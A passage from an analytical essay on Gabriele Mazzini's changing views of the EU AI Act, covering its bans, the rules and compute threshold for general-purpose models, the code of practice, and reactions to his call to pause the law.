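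This brings him close to the critics on one point. In a law on lending alone, elected legislators could choose among the measures in the table. But rules for a single sector can still be product law, as the rules on medical devices are. Mazzini does not say in the 2023 article or the interview with Spence that product law is ill-suited to protecting rights. The critics draw that conclusion, but his doubts about common requirements do not commit him to it.

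He objects more directly to two of the Act's bans. He told Spence that the ban on emotion recognition in schools and workplaces is too rigid. He accepted the concerns about privacy and accuracy as valid, but thought that the technology could help teachers engage pupils and support mental health, and that the GDPR already offered protection. He also criticised the ban on biometric categorisation, which forbids systems that use data such as facial images to infer a person's race, religion, political views or sexual orientation. He told Spence that a developer might need to detect race to correct a racial bias, yet the ban applies "regardless of context or outcome".

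Both objections go too far. The ban on emotion recognition depends on context, since it covers only places where people can seldom refuse and exempts medical and safety uses, as Mazzini partly acknowledged. The ban on biometric categorisation does not cover the labelling of lawfully acquired datasets, so a developer may still sort photographs by ethnic group to check that a training set is balanced. His objection to this ban is stronger if bias appears only once a system is in use and the developer would have to infer individual people's race to measure it.

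In 2026 the legislature left both bans unchanged but added bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider breaks these new bans if its system is meant to produce such material, or if such output is foreseeable and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. This is closer to the kind of rule Mazzini had asked for.

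## General-purpose models and his change of mind

The newest bans depend partly on what a system can foreseeably produce, regardless of its intended purpose, whereas the high-risk rules depend on that purpose. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can rank job applicants as well as write birthday cards, and its developer need not mention either use. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that such a model is hard to place in any of the Act's risk classes because, by definition, it has no specific purpose that could determine its class.

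The Act therefore places the high-risk duties on whoever gives the model a high-risk purpose. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank CVs can become the provider of a high-risk system. From December 2027, it would be responsible for the data and accuracy of a model it did not train and cannot inspect.

### Products that change after sale

Product law also assumes that a product changes little after it leaves the factory. If someone alters a machine so much that the original safety check no longer holds, the change is a "substantial modification" and the machine needs a new assessment. Under the Act, a change is substantial if it affects compliance and the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning, its provider can describe the expected changes in the technical file, and those changes do not count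 as substantial.

This may work for a credit model that retrains every month on new loan data, but it works less well for a CV screener that sends each application to a language model run by another company. If that company replaces the model, the rankings may shift even though the screener's provider has changed nothing. TVBS News' *AI rules too ambiguous, says architect of EU’s AI Act*, an interview from the January 2025 issue of a Taiwanese magazine, lists substantial modification and the term "safety component" among the Act's unresolved problems.

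Software that stops a hospital pump from giving an overdose is clearly a safety component, but a language model has no function until someone builds it into something. If a hospital uses one to summarise the pump's alarms for the night nurse, the model is a convenience as long as she also reads the alarms themselves. The Omnibus's exception for conveniences does not settle whether it becomes a safety component once she stops.

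Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that adapts someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. This threshold is easy to apply and spares nearly all small companies. But it is a poor measure of how much the model's behaviour has changed, since a little extra training can be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

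### The two tiers

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by one estimate cited by Gstrein and colleagues, it had 100 million monthly users by January. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. On 14 June, Parliament adopted a position with rules for "foundation models". President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, and the EU negotiators reached their agreement on 8 December.

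The new rules in the agreement apply to models such as GPT-4, not to products built with them, such as the chatbot that runs on GPT-4. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give the companies that build on the model the information they need. It must also adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

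Models with systemic risk form the upper tier. Their providers must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. A model belongs to this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Sorina Teleanu, who spoke after Mazzini at the Geneva event that Diplo transcribed, asked how anyone could apply this definition. She wondered whether "most advanced" meant yesterday, today or tomorrow, and how a model could exceed the most advanced ones.

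The Act presumes such capabilities if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Mazzini told Samila that the negotiators had to find a dividing line very quickly and that computing power was the only criterion that was somewhat clear. They understood it as a combined measure of a model's size and its training data. By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations is about six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the line.

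The threshold measures the amount of computation used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. In the TVBS article, the legal scholar Ho Chih-hsing questions what justifies testing GPT-4 but exempting GPT-3.5. Training methods also improve, so a model below the threshold today may be more capable than one above it was in 2023. To allow for this, the Act lets the Commission move the threshold or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, and lets a provider whose model is above it argue that the model poses no such risk. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, objects that this discretion leaves companies uncertain about which duties they will face.

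### The code of practice and what now applies

Models need no CE marking or notified body, but the chapter also uses standards, as product law does. A provider that follows a harmonised standard for models will have a presumption of conformity. Until such a standard exists, providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote the code with the Commission's support and finished it in July 2025. It covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and signing it is voluntary.

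Flores Moleón (2026) finds in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* that combining a binding Act with a voluntary code gives large technology companies a growing role as "co-stewards" of their own regulation, and warns of regulatory capture. The same worry applies to technical standards, but a standard at least goes through recognised bodies and is formally cited by the Commission.

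The code has itself needed explaining. One of its commitments requires companies to divide responsibility for systemic risk into four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published fifteen months after the code, interprets this commitment using methods lawyers apply to statutes, such as considering the ordinary meaning of the words and the purpose of the text, and ends with a checklist. A company deciding who should own a risk may therefore have to consult the Act, the code and a commentary on the code.

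The model rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. Providers of models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission enforces the rules itself, through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had these powers for only four months, and Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes growing doubts about whether regulators have the resources to use them.

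### Mazzini's account of the negotiations

While he was an official, Mazzini described the origin of the rules on general-purpose models neutrally. He said in Geneva that the 2021 draft had no such rules and that these models did not fit its pyramid of risk levels, though he had seen people trying to squeeze them in. After ChatGPT made the technology famous, he said, Parliament and Council both felt that the law should deal with it.

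After he left, Mazzini put more weight on fear and haste as explanations. He told the Zurich newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung on 12 September 2025 that ChatGPT had created "enormous time pressure" and fuelled "apocalyptic scenarios", as quoted in English in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*. Legislators attached a new section to a nearly finished law instead of starting a separate process. Their terms were due to end in 2024, and everyone was keen to pass something quickly.

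The dates partly support him. He told Samila that Biden's order played a key role in the choice of computing power as the criterion, and the EU agreement came only 39 days after that order. The US threshold was ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the EU kept the criterion it had partly borrowed from it.

But concern about general-purpose AI predated ChatGPT. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, six days after the launch, and that text already had provisions on general-purpose AI systems, which national governments had been discussing for about a year. If customers might use such a system for a high-risk purpose, its provider would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, in a form the Commission would specify later. A provider could have avoided this by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as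 it did so in good faith.

Mazzini told the Taiwanese magazine that the chapter on general-purpose AI models "would never have existed" without ChatGPT, and he may still be right. The Council's text covered systems rather than models, and it had no tier for systemic risk. But governments had seen the gap in his draft before the public alarm and had tried to close it using product law. Their attempt also supports his point that product law fits general-purpose AI poorly, because a sentence in the instructions could have exempted a very capable system from the rules.

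### Why regulate the model itself?

Suppose a start-up in Valletta builds a CV screener on a language model rented from a large developer. The model was trained on little Maltese text and scores applicants who write in Maltese too low. The start-up can test for this and warn its customers, but it cannot see the training data or retrain the model. Under the 2021 draft, the start-up would still have carried the provider's duties, as would every other company that built a high-risk system on the same model. Yet the developer could have fixed the fault for all of them at once.

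This was Parliament's main argument for rules on models. Gstrein and colleagues cite Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of Parliament, who said Parliament wanted to consider the whole value chain and deal with harms such as language bias early in development, whatever the final application. The argument is hard to reconcile with a simple preference for regulating uses. It should appeal to Mazzini in particular because he worries most about small companies, and those that build on someone else's model badly need the documentation that the lower tier requires developers to provide.

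The upper tier needs a separate justification. Someone who uses a model to write phishing emails or attack software needs no downstream product, so no other provider can prevent the harm. Harm can also occur before any sale. Jahangir reports that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate over who is responsible when systems cause harm during testing. Classic product law starts to apply when a product goes on the market, whereas the upper tier also covers risks from a model's development.

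Mazzini is sceptical about this part. He told Spence in March 2025 that some policymakers had focused too much on "extreme, hypothetical risks". That objection has since become weaker, because some of the incidents that legislators now discuss have happened. His complaint about the drafting does not depend on that objection, because a threshold chosen in a hurry and a code that needs a commentary can be poor law even if the risks are real.

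### How his verdict changed

In Geneva in April 2024, Mazzini defended the Act as a choice. He conceded that every regulation is a burden, but said the EU did not want discriminatory AI or unsafe medical devices. When the moderator joked that everyone was equally confused about the law, Mazzini asked to put on record that he had not said so. He did say that having the rules for general-purpose models ready within twelve months was a challenge.

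Mazzini was more specific about his doubts over small companies when he spoke to Samila in midsummer, shortly before he left. He said the legislature should have been bolder, for example by exempting some companies from some rules until they reached a certain size.

On 1 August 2024, the day the Act entered into force, a Bloomberg column reported Mazzini as saying that the bar might be too high. The French MEP Androuët (2024) quoted the remark in a written question, *Fears and regrets expressed by Gabriele Mazzini about the Artificial Intelligence Act*, and asked whether the Commission shared his fears. According to her summary, he expected legal uncertainty to paralyse European companies and benefit American ones.

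That autumn he criticised the final text more openly. According to the notes to SHIFT's *Architect of the EU AI Act Expresses Concerns* (2024), a podcast recorded in Vienna, he quit because of his concerns about implementation and competitiveness. In a November interview, Aurora Live's *Gabriele Mazzini: Lead Author Explains the EU AI Act for Business Leaders* (2024), he said that regulating foundation models and removing the possibility of updating the definition of AI had both made the Act less future-proof. He still hoped that other countries would adopt the risk-based approach. He told the Taiwanese magazine that he was writing a paper on the Act and kept asking himself, as he reread it, "How can this possibly be reasonable?"

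Alongside his criticism after leaving, Mazzini made much the same case for product law as he had in office. In an undated interview with the consultancy EY, he said the Act's central idea was to certify AI in sensitive areas before it does damage, because people adopt technology that they trust.

By spring 2025 he was criticising the law's design itself. On 1 April he told Spence that the EU's model had become "too complex, too broad and too rigid", and recommended starting sector by sector, with "real, courageous exemptions" for small companies. He suggested exempting companies below a set turnover from certain duties. He admitted that small companies can build harmful systems too, which is a serious problem for the idea. Toy law does not let a small workshop sell bears with loose eyes, because the danger to the child is the same whatever the maker's size. In the same interview he said he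 still believed in the value of regulating AI.

In slides for a Swiss audience on 22 August 2025, Mazzini sums up his original aims as "less is more" and describes the model rules as vague, with "essential details left to CoP", the code of practice. He also counts more than 70 follow-up tasks for the Commission and lists the guidance it had issued by then. By his page counts, that guidance runs to roughly 250 pages, compared with 144 for the Act. The longest document, at 135 pages, explains the bans, four of which were in the Commission's own proposal. The documents on general-purpose models total about 100 pages. Judged by page count, both the late additions and parts of the original proposal need a great deal of explaining.

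In the NZZ interview three weeks later, Mazzini said he now wanted the EU to "stop it and undo what already applies", or else to change the Act substantially. He doubted whether AI technology should be regulated at all, and thought closing specific legal gaps would have been better.

The last two remarks are only a partial reversal. Mazzini had always said that he wanted to regulate uses and not the technology, and closing gaps is still regulation. But in April he had wanted a narrower law, and in September 2025 he was willing to halt the existing one. The main rules that already applied by then were the bans and the new model rules. Undoing those would mostly have removed other people's additions, while stopping the rest would have halted the high-risk rules, which were his own work.

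### Replies to the interview

Four days later, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and central banker, called for a pause in the high-risk rules. He was more content with the rules for general-purpose models, the part that Mazzini blamed most. PYMNTS quotes him as saying that the first rules had "landed without major complications" and that the code and guidelines had clarified responsibilities. His remark is weak evidence that the model rules work, because he made it only six weeks after they took effect and almost a year before the Commission could fine anyone.

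Fredrik Erixon, who directs the think tank ECIPE, had known Mazzini as a thoughtful official and found such criticism from him remarkable. In *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, Erixon rejects what he takes to be the implication that the general-purpose rules are the whole problem. He also faults the Act's basic legal concepts and its attempt to put rights into practice through a law about one fast-changing technology. He adds that Mazzini stressed the importance of other EU laws early on, but that the analysis behind the proposal contained little about them. He thinks a short pause would delay the Act without improving it.

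Erixon is right about where many of the problems came from, but Mazzini had conceded part of this in the spring, when he criticised the Act's breadth and its burden on small companies, both of which come largely from the 2021 design.

Silicon Continent likewise argues that the rush after ChatGPT cannot explain the high-risk categories, which are older. It gives the example of an American entrepreneur who would not enter the European market because his or her tutoring software, which adapts to each child, counts as high-risk under the Act. The article also lists the Act's many supervisory bodies among the older faults. This is partly mistaken, because according to Mazzini's Geneva talk, the AI Office, the scientific panel and the advisory forum came only with the rules for general-purpose models.

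The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act should include ways to track its effects and change course. Mazzini had sought some of this flexibility through a list of uses and a definition of AI that the Commission could update, but only the power to update the list survived the negotiations.

Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules Mazzini designed but left in force the general-purpose model rules he had wanted to undo. Fazlioglu, in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, notes that the Act's overall structure and risk-based approach remain intact. No public comment by Mazzini on the Omnibus has been found.
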